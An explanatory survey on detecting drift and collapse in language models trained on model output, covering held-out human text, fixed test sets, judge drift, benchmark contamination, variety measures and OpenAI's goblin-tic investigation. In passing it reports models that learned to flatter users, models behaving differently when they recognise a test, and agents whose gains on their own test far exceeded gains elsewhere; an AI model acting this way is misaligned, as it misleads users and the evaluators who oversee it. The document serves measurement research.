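Mixing human text into training slows drift, but measuring drift requires human text that was kept out of training, because a model becomes better at predicting passages it has trained on. If a developer trained on its whole archive, perplexity on the archive could fall while perplexity on all other human writing rose. For models trained on human text, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* reports perplexity on their training corpus, which shows how closely the models fit that corpus but not how well they predict other writing.

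A developer has to set aside some of the human-written text before training begins, and keep copies and long quotations of it out of the training data. The developer also should not use the held-out passages as prompts for generating training data, since the model's continuations would carry some of the passages' content into training. Test questions can leak into training data in similar ways.

It can be hard to confirm that a text was held out. *Dreams are more "predictable" than you think* compared the perplexity of dream reports with that of the wikitext2 articles. OLMo, one of the models it tested, had trained on part of Wikipedia, so the articles should have had a large advantage, but the difference was small. The study suggests that some or all of the articles may have been missing from that part.

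Holding a million words of English out of training would make no noticeable difference to a model like Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, which trained on 30 trillion tokens. For a language with only ten million words online, the same sample would be a tenth of the available text, and a model may need that text in training to avoid the loss the test is meant to detect.

### Establishing that people wrote it

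The simplest evidence that a person wrote a text is its age. Text from before 2022 predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, although smaller amounts of machine-written text existed earlier. The date should come from an archived copy, because a website's owner can edit an old page without changing its date. But developers are most likely to have already trained on old public text. Private letters or unpublished records are safer for testing, though they may not resemble the writing a model normally has to predict.

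For newer text, a developer can rely on provenance records, which document who wrote something, when and with what tools. For instance, a university could keep essays that students wrote under supervision. Such records are expensive to make and rarely exist for web pages. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that companies could share information about where text came from, but say it is unclear how anyone could track model output at scale.

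A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's output so that software can recognise it later. Finding one is good evidence that a model wrote the text, but many models may not use watermarks, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that a human wrote it.

Detectors look for signs of machine writing in the text itself, such as words that are unusually easy for a language model to predict. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, take a similar approach to whole collections of documents. Their program measures the variety of words, how quickly frequencies fall from common phrases to rare ones, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. It then calculates how unusual the collection is compared with a sample of older human text:

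s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f contains the three measurements, μ contains their averages in the human sample, and Σ describes how they vary together in that sample. A difference from the average counts for more if human texts rarely differ that much.

In tests on single documents from four text generators, a randomly chosen generated document scored higher than a human-written one between 82 and 96 per cent of the time. For these tests, the researchers removed any scoring model related to the generator. Each test used only 12 documents of each kind, and results varied considerably between runs.

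Myakala and colleagues also set the program to wrongly flag 5 per cent of human text. When they chose the threshold from the same 15 documents that supplied the averages, the program flagged 21.1 per cent of encyclopedic, legal and clinical text. When they chose the threshold by repeatedly sampling a separate set of 100 documents, the rate was between 4.4 and 6.7 per cent in all six kinds of text. These figures are weak evidence about real human writing, because the researchers generated everything except the source code from templates. They also used a simpler substitute for the three language models and have not yet tested text from models trained repeatedly on their own output.

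Even a fairly good detector would leave some model text in a test set meant to be human-written. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that models generated about 30 per cent of the internet's content as of 2025. If 300 of 1,000 pages were generated, a detector that caught 80 per cent of model text and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human text would pass 665 human pages and 60 generated ones. About 8 per cent of the pages that passed would be model text.

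Detectors can also bias the test set in a subtler way. If software accepts text as human because language models predict it poorly, the test set will contain too much unpredictable writing and too little plain prose. If later models write text that passes the detector, new samples will contain more model output, and perplexity on those samples could fall even as the models drift further from human writing. Jarvis and colleagues add that automatic filters may remove unusual but authentic language, which a test for the loss of rare language most needs.

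### Old text and a changing world

An archive from 2021 cannot show whether a model has followed later changes in language or fact. Suppose a company changes its name. In the archive, 95 per cent of references use the old name, but only 30 per cent of current references do. On the choice of name in the archive, a model that still matches 2021 usage has an average loss of 0.20, while one that matches current usage has a loss of 1.16. On current text, the first model's loss is 2.11 and the second's is 0.61. A developer that tested only on the archive would prefer the outdated model.

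Human text in training can go out of date too. Wang and colleagues prove that if the real data in every round come from the same biased source, the models converge on that source instead of the true distribution. By the same reasoning, a developer that relied on a 2021 archive to keep its models stable would pull them back towards the language of 2021. Jarvis and colleagues describe a social form of this problem called value-lock, in which models preserve a word's old meaning after a community has deliberately changed it.

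The remedy is to collect new human text regularly and keep the old samples. A developer can then run an old version of the model and the latest one on the same new sample, so that the text's own entropy cancels out. Comparing last year's score on last year's text with this year's score on new text does not work, because the new text may be harder to predict. If the latest version does better on new writing and worse only on outdated names and facts, it is probably keeping up with changes in the world. If it also does worse on old passages about things that have not changed, such as how to prune an apple tree, it may be drifting.

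New human text is less independent of model output than old text, even when it is written under supervision. Someone writing an essay in 2026 may have picked up phrases from years of reading model-written prose. A model could then score well on the essay partly because people have started to write more like models.

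## Fixed test sets for successive model versions

Perplexity on human text measures how well a model predicts that text, but a model can predict it well and still get worse at answering questions or fixing software. A developer can check for such losses with a frozen evaluation set, a set of test items and scoring rules that stays the same across successive versions of a model.

The test conditions have to stay fixed along with the items. Scores can depend on the wording of the instructions, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts it gets, how much randomness the developer allows in its answers, and even the computer that runs the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that some checks in SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, could fail because of the operating system or the version of Python. If a developer has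 to change any of these conditions, it should rerun the old version of the model under the new conditions.

### Keeping the judge fixed

A program can check a sum or run code, but essays and advice need a judge, often a language model. Replacing that judge with a newer model can change the scores even if the answers stay the same.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three judge models scored the same research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma judge may have been slightly stricter, though the evidence was weak. The new Mistral judge gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each one. Replacing the old Mistral judge with the new one would have changed 59 per cent of the proposals selected as the top 30 per cent.

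If a new judge is only more lenient, the developer can adjust the scores. If it ranks answers differently, the developer must regrade the old answers. If it gives almost everything the same score, the developer should not use it. Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new judge with about 200 gradings of items of known quality to find out which problem it has.

Regrading old answers does not help when the judge and the model have drifted in the same direction. Suppose that 80 of every 100 answers from version 1 are good, but only 70 of every 100 from version 5, because it has learned to flatter users. The original judge scores both correctly. The developer then builds a new judge from version 5, and this judge accepts ten flattering answers that the original would have rejected. Version 5 now scores 80, so quality seems unchanged. Regrading version 1's answers would not reveal the decline, because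 the new judge would still give them about 80. Zhang and Yang cite earlier evidence that judges can favour related models, but their experiment did not test shared drift.

Keeping the original judge avoids this problem if the developer can still run it. A developer can save a copy of an openly released judge, but a company may change or withdraw one it offers only online. An old judge may also be too weak to grade a much better model's answers.

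*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having people grade a fixed set of answers once, then having the current judge regrade them at regular intervals. Since the answers and the human grades never change, only a change in the judge can widen the gap between its grades and the human ones. When Li switched the judge from one Gemini model to another, the method correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 runs. But if the fixed answers date from before the model began to flatter users, they may not reveal that a new judge rewards flattery, so the developer would also need people to grade some recent answers.

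### Detecting a slow decline

Suppose a test has 1,000 items and a model's true accuracy starts at 80 per cent and falls by one percentage point with each update. The standard error of one score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 points. If two versions' errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the developer would raise an alarm when the measured drop exceeded about 3.5 points.

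Each update lowers the score by one point, which is well below the alarm threshold, so comparing each version only with the previous one could miss the decline indefinitely. By the fourth update, the model is four points below the original, which is enough to raise an alarm. Measured scores vary by chance, so neither outcome is certain. Each comparison with the previous version has about an 8 per cent chance of raising an alarm, while a comparison with the original has a 58 per cent chance after four updates and 89 per cent after six.

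The developer can do better by using the fact that both versions answered the same items. Their errors are not really independent, because both tend to fail on the hardest questions. A paired comparison looks at the items on which the versions differ. If b is the share of items that only the old version gets right and c is the share that only the new version gets right, the drop is b − c, and its standard error with n items is

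√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Suppose b is 8 per cent and c is 4 per cent when the developer compares the original with the version after four updates. The standard error falls to 1.1 points, and the chance of detecting the four-point drop rises from 58 to 96 per cent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired comparisons for this reason. Averaging several answers to each question also helps, because a model may be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. In a worked example in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging reduces the standard error of a paired comparison from 4 points to between 1 and 2.

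Counting paraphrases of a question as separate questions can make a test look more precise than it is, because ten paraphrases provide less evidence than ten different questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats all the paraphrases of a question as one unit. It also cites research finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. To check its method, it compares two sets of answers from the same model, where any apparent drift must be a false alarm.

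Finding no drop does not prove that a model is stable. With a standard error of 1.1 points, two versions with identical scores could still differ by about two points. A developer that wants to show stability should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, then use enough test items to rule out one that large. Published rankings often ignore this uncertainty. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed nine models' MMLU scores and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

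Frequent checking creates the opposite problem, false alarms. Li found that a common method, which repeats a test at the 5 per cent level after every new observation, raised false alarms in 75 per cent of the data streams that had not changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, a stake of 1 has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever growing to 20. A developer that raises an alarm only when the stake reaches 20 can therefore check as often as it likes, with an overall false alarm risk of at most 5 per cent.

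### How reuse wears out a test

Even a secret test becomes less reliable when a developer repeatedly uses it to make decisions. Suppose a developer trains 100 variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and tests them all on the same 1,000 items. If their chance errors are independent, the best variant will score about 83 per cent. If every variant's true accuracy had fallen to 77 per cent, the best would still score about 80, so the developer would see no decline. A company that publishes only its best result benefits from the same kind of luck.

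*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout designed to limit this effect. Developers can use the training set freely, but they can query the hidden holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares a result on the training set with the same result on the holdout. If the two are close, the algorithm confirms only that they are close, which reveals very little about the hidden items. If they differ, the developer has fitted the training set too closely, and the algorithm returns the holdout result with noise added.

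The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single item can affect an answer. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) points out that developers can use the technique without understanding it. The number of queries that Thresholdout can answer reliably grows exponentially with the number of holdout items, n, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows no faster than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this condition as a limitation. The holdout items must also be independent draws from the same source as the training set, so a language-model developer would need a practice set that closely resembled the hidden test.

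*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a scoring method of the same name for competitions in which people submit many entries. The method releases a new score only if that score beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the margin is one point and the previous best is 80, an entry that scores 80.6 gets 80, while one that scores 81.4 gets 81 because the method also rounds scores. Entrants therefore cannot build on tiny differences that may be luck.

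With k submissions and n test items, Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the reported best score is at most proportional to

(log k / n)^(1/3)

Going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises this limit by only 26 per cent. With ordinary scoring, the error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, which would be a 32-fold increase. But the guarantee is weak for small tests. With 1,000 submissions and 1,000 items, the limit is 19 percentage points before including a constant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant uses. Ten teams at one company that shared their results could therefore need a test ten times as large.

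The standard Ladder would be a poor way to monitor drift because it would still report 80 after a model's score fell from 80 to 76. A developer could reverse the rule and release a new score only when it fell below the previous worst by a set margin. By symmetry, the same guarantee would apply to the worst score.

In practice, reusing a test set has often done less damage than these worst cases suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. It compared the public rankings that entrants used throughout each competition with final rankings based on a separate test, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. But Kaggle withheld the test answers from entrants, whereas a language model may have trained on the answers to its own test.

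### New questions and leaked answers

A developer can check whether a test still gives reliable scores by having people create new items in the same way as the originals. Researchers did this for ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, and later for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, for which the new set of problems is called GSM1k. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* concludes from research on ImageNet and other datasets that accuracy figures do not carry over to new data, even similar data, but rankings of models usually do.

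The developer should also test an old version of the model on both sets, because new items, like new samples of human text, may be harder. Suppose version 1 scores 80 per cent on the old items and 75 per cent on the new ones, while version 5 scores 82 and 72. The new items are harder for both versions, but version 5 scores three points lower than version 1 on these questions, which neither has seen, despite its apparent two-point improvement on the old ones.

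The most likely cause of such a reversal is contamination, meaning that test questions or answers have entered the training data. Contamination can easily hide drift. If a model's true accuracy falls from 80 to 76 per cent but it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test questions, it will score 80.8 per cent (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 76).

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the instructions alone. Of 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed, 59.4 per cent had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended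 SWE-Bench Pro instead.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of that replacement on 8 July 2026, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best models' scores on the replacement's public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. If so, a model that solved every sound task would score only about 70 from those tasks, so at least ten points of the 80.3 must have come from broken ones.

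*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found direct evidence of leaked answers in models that had not yet been post-trained. The researchers let four models keep writing after they had answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, including a spelling mistake in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 per cent.

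When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average score across 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. This adjustment is deliberately harsh, because a model that has memorised a problem may also be able to solve it. *BenchChecker* (2026) instead excluded contaminated tasks from two programming tests. Scores for the ten best entries on each test fell by up to 11.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and up to 55.9 per cent on Multi-SWE-bench.

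Contamination can differ between successive versions of the same model. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output appeared to contain hidden grading rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When researchers asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for one task, harmonising a melody, its answer included four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden tests. The counts are approximate because an automatic judge produced them, but a higher score for the newer version could partly reflect greater exposure to the test.

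Leaks do not always distort results. *GIM* (2026) compared 47 model configurations on public and private questions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.97, and no model did conspicuously better on the public questions. This suggests that the public questions were still reliable at the time of the study, but later models will have had more time to train on them.

### Saturation and gaps in coverage

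A test becomes saturated when the best models score too close together to tell apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language-model tests. Older and smaller tests tended to be more saturated, though the difference by age alone was not statistically significant. Private tests were no less saturated than public ones, but the study included only four private tests.

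The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers measured uncertainty. They treated a test with n items as if it had only √n, so 1,000 items counted as about 32. If the top five models scored between 80 and 85 per cent on such a test, it would qualify as highly saturated, but its saturation would be very low if all 1,000 items counted. Akhtar and colleagues report that only 18 per cent of the tests stayed in the same saturation category when they used the full number of items, although the tests' relative order was similar.

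A saturated test can still reveal a decline. If a model scores 99 per cent on 1,000 items, the standard error is only 0.3 points, so a later score of 97 per cent would be a clear warning. But a model could lose much of its ability on difficult problems before it began to fail the easy ones on the test.

More basically, a fixed test detects only the kinds of drift that its items and scoring rules cover. OpenAI, for example, had no launch test for sycophancy when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

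A scoring rule can miss something important even when the test items are good. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared automatic grading of AI-written code with the decisions of software project maintainers. On a scale where the original human fixes score 100 per cent, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 points below the automatic pass rate. A model's code could therefore become harder to maintain without lowering its automatic score.

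Developers cannot anticipate every fault, but they can keep old versions of their models and test them later. If users discover a new kind of flattery in version 6, the developer can write a test for it and run that test on versions 1 to 6 to see when the problem began.

### Replacing items without losing the comparison

The simplest protection against contamination is to keep the test items private from the start. *M-GATE* (2026), which introduces a language and translation test with private questions, notes that contamination can sometimes be detected afterwards but not reversed. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) keeps 76 of its 100 programming tasks private and checks its tasks for similarity to 93 public datasets. However, outsiders cannot look for broken items in a private test, and the questions are not fully secret if an outside tester has to send them to the developer's servers for every run.

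Post-dated tests use items that appeared after a model's training data ended. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used questions that their creator had kept private until publication, and looked for remaining contamination by comparing models whose training data ended at different times. But items that are new to version 1 may be in the training data for version 5. To compare the two fairly, a developer needs items that are newer than version 5's data but don't require knowledge of recent events, which version 1 would lack.

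Rotating tests regularly replace some or all of their items. Akhtar and colleagues recommend rotating hidden groups of questions. After each rotation, the developer has to run the old version of the model on the new items to keep the scores comparable.

If the old version is no longer available, only the items that appear in both tests can link the scores. Suppose the developer keeps 200 of the 1,000 items at each change, and successive versions differ on 6 per cent of them. Each link then has a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the developer uses different linking items each time, the standard error of the total change over four updates is about 3.5 points. The chance of detecting a four-point loss would be about 21 per cent, compared with 96 per cent in the earlier paired comparison on 1,000 unchanged items.

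Using the same 200 items throughout would stop these errors from adding up, but those items would be the most likely to leak, and a leak would make new versions seem better than they were. A developer could instead set aside a large group of items only for occasionally comparing new versions with the original.

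## What a model's own outputs can and cannot reveal

A developer might try to detect a feedback loop from a model's own outputs alone, because they are free, current and plentiful, while test questions and archives of human writing cost money to collect and go out of date. The usual approach is to look for a loss of variety. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* lists falling entropy, fewer distinct phrases and a rise in the probability of already common words among the signs of collapse.

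### Measuring variety

One measure is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. If token i has probability pᵢ, the entropy in bits is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits, while one token at 97 per cent and three at 1 per cent give 0.24 bits. Entropy measures only how spread out these probabilities are. To measure how well the model predicts what people wrote, we need its cross-entropy on human text.

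To calculate the score exactly, a developer needs the probability of every possible token, which outsiders usually cannot get. In *No Model Required*, Mitchell (2026) had probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rescaled them to sum to one. The score also depends on which model supplies the probabilities, so a model update can change the score of the same document.

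Mitchell's preferred measure needs nothing but text. For each word i in a document of n words, it finds Λᵢ, the length of the shortest run of words starting there that has not appeared earlier in the document. The estimated entropy, in bits per word, is

n log₂ n / ΣΛᵢ

In a 1,500-word document, the estimate is 3.5 bits if it takes an average of 3 words to reach something new, and 0.8 bits if it takes 13.

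A simpler method is to calculate the share of phrases that are distinct. "The more we learn, the more we learn, the more we learn" contains ten three-word sequences, but only four are different, so it scores 40 per cent. Longer documents contain more repetition, so both text measures need to compare passages of similar length.

Two answers can share few words and still make the same point. To measure variety of meaning, researchers use a second model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then calculate how widely the embeddings spread out. The prompts and the embedding model have to stay the same from one measurement to the next.

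Word-frequency monitoring counts how often particular words appear. It needs many outputs and a comparison text written for a similar purpose. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the situation requires. A raw count cannot identify a tic by itself, because a medical answer may need to repeat "dose" twenty times.

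### How copying reduces variety

Suppose each generation of a model simply copies n outputs, which it picks at random from the previous generation's outputs and may pick more than once. Let D be the chance that two random outputs from the old generation differ. If we pick two outputs from the new generation in the same way, there is a 1/n chance that we pick the same one twice. Otherwise they are separate draws from the old generation and differ with probability D. The expected variety of the new generation is therefore

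D × (1 − 1/n)

After t generations, variety is D × (1 − 1/n)ᵗ, where D is the starting variety and n is the number of outputs in each generation. Variety halves in about 69 generations when n is 100, and in about 693,000 when n is a million. Real models can lose variety much faster if developers set them to favour likely words.

The expected share of each answer stays the same across generations. If an answer makes up 30 per cent of the first generation's outputs, its average share over many runs remains 30 per cent. But in any single run, the shares drift until one answer has replaced all the others. The answer that started at 30 per cent takes over in 30 per cent of runs and disappears from the rest, so an average over runs would hide the collapse.

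*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) found a similar split with an AI agent that adds to its own store of notes. From one starting condition, all but 3.6 per cent of 220 runs ended at one of two opposite extremes. A company can observe only one run of its own model, so it can learn more from a fall in variety than from the share of any particular answer.

### Changes that leave variety the same

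Suppose a model rates users' business plans out of ten, and its ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. After several rounds of training on users' approval, the average is 8 and the standard deviation is still 1. The entropy of a bell curve with standard deviation σ is

½ ln(2πeσ²)

The average does not appear in this formula, so the entropy is 1.42 both times. The model may have become much more flattering without any change in the variety of its ratings.

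A comparison with old ratings would show the two-point rise, but not whether the model had changed or the plans had improved. If the developer had kept the old model, they could run it on the new plans. An average of 6 would mean that the model had changed, although the old model might have been too harsh. The developer would need to know how the businesses did to tell which ratings were better.

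Outsiders may not know which model they are testing. Wu and colleagues report that on 25 September 2026 Xiaomi replaced one of its models with a version less prone to repetition but kept the same API name. Anyone who compared outputs from before and after that date could have mistaken the replacement for a gradual change.

Human writing changes too, which makes it an unreliable baseline. Wu and colleagues redrew monthly data on several collections of text, including research papers. The papers had begun to vary less in complexity before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so the launch cannot have started the narrowing.

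### How OpenAI traced its models' goblins

A feedback loop can also spread a habit that measures of variety would miss. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes how its models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. After users complained in November 2025 that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI began to investigate the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the investigation. They found that "goblin" had become 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT after the launch and "gremlin" 52 per cent, but the increases did not seem especially alarming.

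Users and staff noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which had instructions to be playful and undercut pretension. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

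PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports that, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, mentions of goblins rose by 3,881 per cent with the Nerdy personality, 737 per cent with Quirky and 64 per cent with the default, but fell with Efficient and Professional. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly across personalities. Comparing personalities over the same period is a good way to rule out changes in the world, but people who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games.

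OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to outputs with either word.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words became more common in outputs with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in outputs without the instructions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

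The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, and the model began mentioning goblins more often. When OpenAI used model outputs for fine-tuning, those mentions became examples to imitate in the next round of training, which could strengthen the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics.

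OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress the habit.

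There is strong evidence that the reward favoured goblins. It is less clear how much reused outputs contributed to their persistence, because the original reward may also have influenced GPT-5.5. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would have had to train one version with the creature examples in its fine-tuning data and another without them.

OpenAI found the cause in its own records, but users and employees told it where to look. Nobody had been tracking the word "goblin" until the safety researcher asked. People also had to decide which mentions were a fault, since most mentions of frogs in the training data were legitimate.

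A program could monitor every word, but it would raise many false alarms. Testing 50,000 words for a change at the usual 5 per cent significance level would produce about 2,500 alarms even if nothing had changed. Ranking words by how much they had increased might have put "goblin" near the top, probably alongside names from the news. Checking for a fall in entropy would not have helped, because entropy rises slightly when a rare word becomes more common.

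### Missed collapses

Even a real loss of variety may not show up on the measure a developer has chosen. Mitchell fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B for six generations on documents written by the model itself. In each generation, the model produced 80 documents and Mitchell selected 40 for training. One chain of models used random selection, another used the documents with the highest entropy in the model's probabilities, and a third used those with the highest entropy in the text itself.

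The first measure fell sharply after one round and then followed almost the same path in all three chains, so it could not show that their writing had become very different. By the sixth generation, text entropy was 0.79 bits per word with random selection, 1.16 with selection by the model's probabilities and 1.43 with selection by text entropy. In a 1,500-word document, that means it took about 13, 9 and 7 words respectively to reach something new.

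The model that produced more varied text was not more capable. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short passage, all three chains fell from 72.9 per cent to between 65 and 66. Scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics did not change significantly. A developer that monitored only text entropy would have thought the third chain was much healthier than the first, even though the two did about equally well on all three tests.

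Embedding measures can disagree as well. In *SIGMA* (2026), Gu, Pang and colleagues trained a model for 50 generations on a mixture of real text and its own output. They used two measures of embedding spread, one of them cautious because it allowed for the worst case among outputs they had not examined. The other measure fell by 1,537 on a logarithmic scale, while the cautious one fell by only 2. Averaged over the 384 embedding dimensions, the larger drop means that variation in a typical dimension shrank about 55-fold.

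When Gu and colleagues restarted each generation from the original model, so that only the data carried over, variation in a typical dimension shrank by about a third. They treat a gap between the two measures as a sign of early collapse. But a developer that relied only on the conservative measure would have missed the much larger of the two contractions.

A model's outputs can vary in wording even when their ideas are repetitive. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that repeatedly edited the code for training or prompting a model and kept the edits that improved a test score. Over 500 rounds, the text of the edits remained varied, but the number of different kinds of change fell by 50 to 70 per cent. By round 300, the gains on the agents' own test were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains on separate tests. This loop did not retrain the agents on their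 own outputs, but varied wording could also hide repetitive ideas in a loop that did.

### Early warnings and false alarms

An early warning would be valuable because late repairs are harder. In *Silent Collapse* (2026), Zhang tried to repair a collapsing model with a short round of training that included 0.5 per cent original data. The model's perplexity on the same kind of data, where lower is better, was 64 when the repair started from generation 2 and 124 when it started from generation 8.

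Zhang proposed an alarm that goes off when entropy on a fixed set of prompts falls below half its original value. In five runs of a small model trained on children's stories, the alarm always went off before collapse, which Zhang defined as a lasting rise in perplexity to more than five times its lowest earlier value. The median lead was two generations. Because all five runs collapsed, the experiment could not measure how often the alarm would go off in a run that did not collapse.

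A further experiment with GPT-2 and Wikipedia articles included a run that kept 10 per cent real text in every generation:

| Generation | Entropy, no fixed share of real text | Perplexity | Entropy, 10% real text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

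The alarm threshold was 1.74, half of the starting entropy. In the run with 10 per cent real text, entropy fell below the threshold in generation 2, but the model never collapsed and ended with slightly lower perplexity than it started with. This false alarm came two generations earlier than the true alarm in the other run.

The length of the warning also depends on how high perplexity has to rise before it counts as collapse. In the run that collapsed, entropy crossed the threshold in generation 4, three generations before perplexity passed five times its minimum. But perplexity had already reached double its minimum in generation 4, so an alarm set at that level would have given the same warning.

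Zhang also used entropy to decide how much generated text to include in training. On the children's stories, this prevented collapse and gave a final perplexity of 11.9. A constant share of 27 per cent generated text did slightly better (10.9), as did a randomly shuffled schedule (11.6). Most of the benefit seems to have come from using less generated text, not from responding to entropy.

A fair test of alarms has to fix the false-alarm rate in advance, since an alarm that is always on never misses anything. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (Mullett, 2026) required a rate between 3 and 7 per cent and tested alarms on stock-market crashes and a simulated film recommender that kept learning from its own recommendations. None of the alarms qualified in either case. Mullett's own alarm never went off at its planned settings, so it missed all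 35,584 collapses in the recommender data.

On the market data, one alarm was more likely to go off in quiet periods (14 of 38) than in crashes (4 of 16). The recommender results were less discouraging than the rejections suggest. The alarm that came closest to passing caught 11.1 per cent of collapses with a false-alarm rate of 1.4 per cent, and failed partly because it went off too rarely. Mullett also examined published perplexity figures from a language-model collapse experiment and found changes in the expected direction, but did not measure false alarms.

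Better alarms may require access to a model's internal activity. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied responses in which a language model gets stuck repeating text. They allowed false alarms on up to 5 per cent of healthy responses. Six methods that used only the text or the model's confidence gave early warnings little more often than random alarms did. Simple classifiers that used the model's internal activity gave warnings before most of these failures in two of the three models, typically 137 to 232 tokens ahead. These failures happen within one response, so the result may not apply to decline over several generations.

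Some collapses leave almost no time to react. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (2026) describes a model that learned from a copy of itself. Its average response grew from about 2,555 tokens to 6,690 in a single training step, then stayed near the maximum length. Anyone monitoring response length would have seen no gradual rise beforehand, though other measurements may have changed earlier.

### Why preference training also reduces variety

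A fall in variety does not prove that there is a feedback loop, because preference training is meant to make some answers more common than others. A standard form of reinforcement learning moves an answer's probability from p towards

p × e^(r/β) / Z

Here r is the answer's reward score, β controls how closely the model stays to its original behaviour, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a model gives four answers with equal probability, and people's ratings lead the reward model to score one of them two points above the rest. If β is 1, that answer's probability rises from 25 to 71 per cent, and the chance that two sampled answers differ falls from 75 to 47 per cent. If β is 0.5, that chance falls to 10 per cent. One round of training is enough to reduce variety this much, even if the ratings are accurate and no model has ever trained on another model's text.

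A fall in the variety of a model's answers may be an improvement. Users would be better off with less variety if three out of four answers gave the wrong dose of a medicine, but they would probably prefer more if they had asked for a cat's name.

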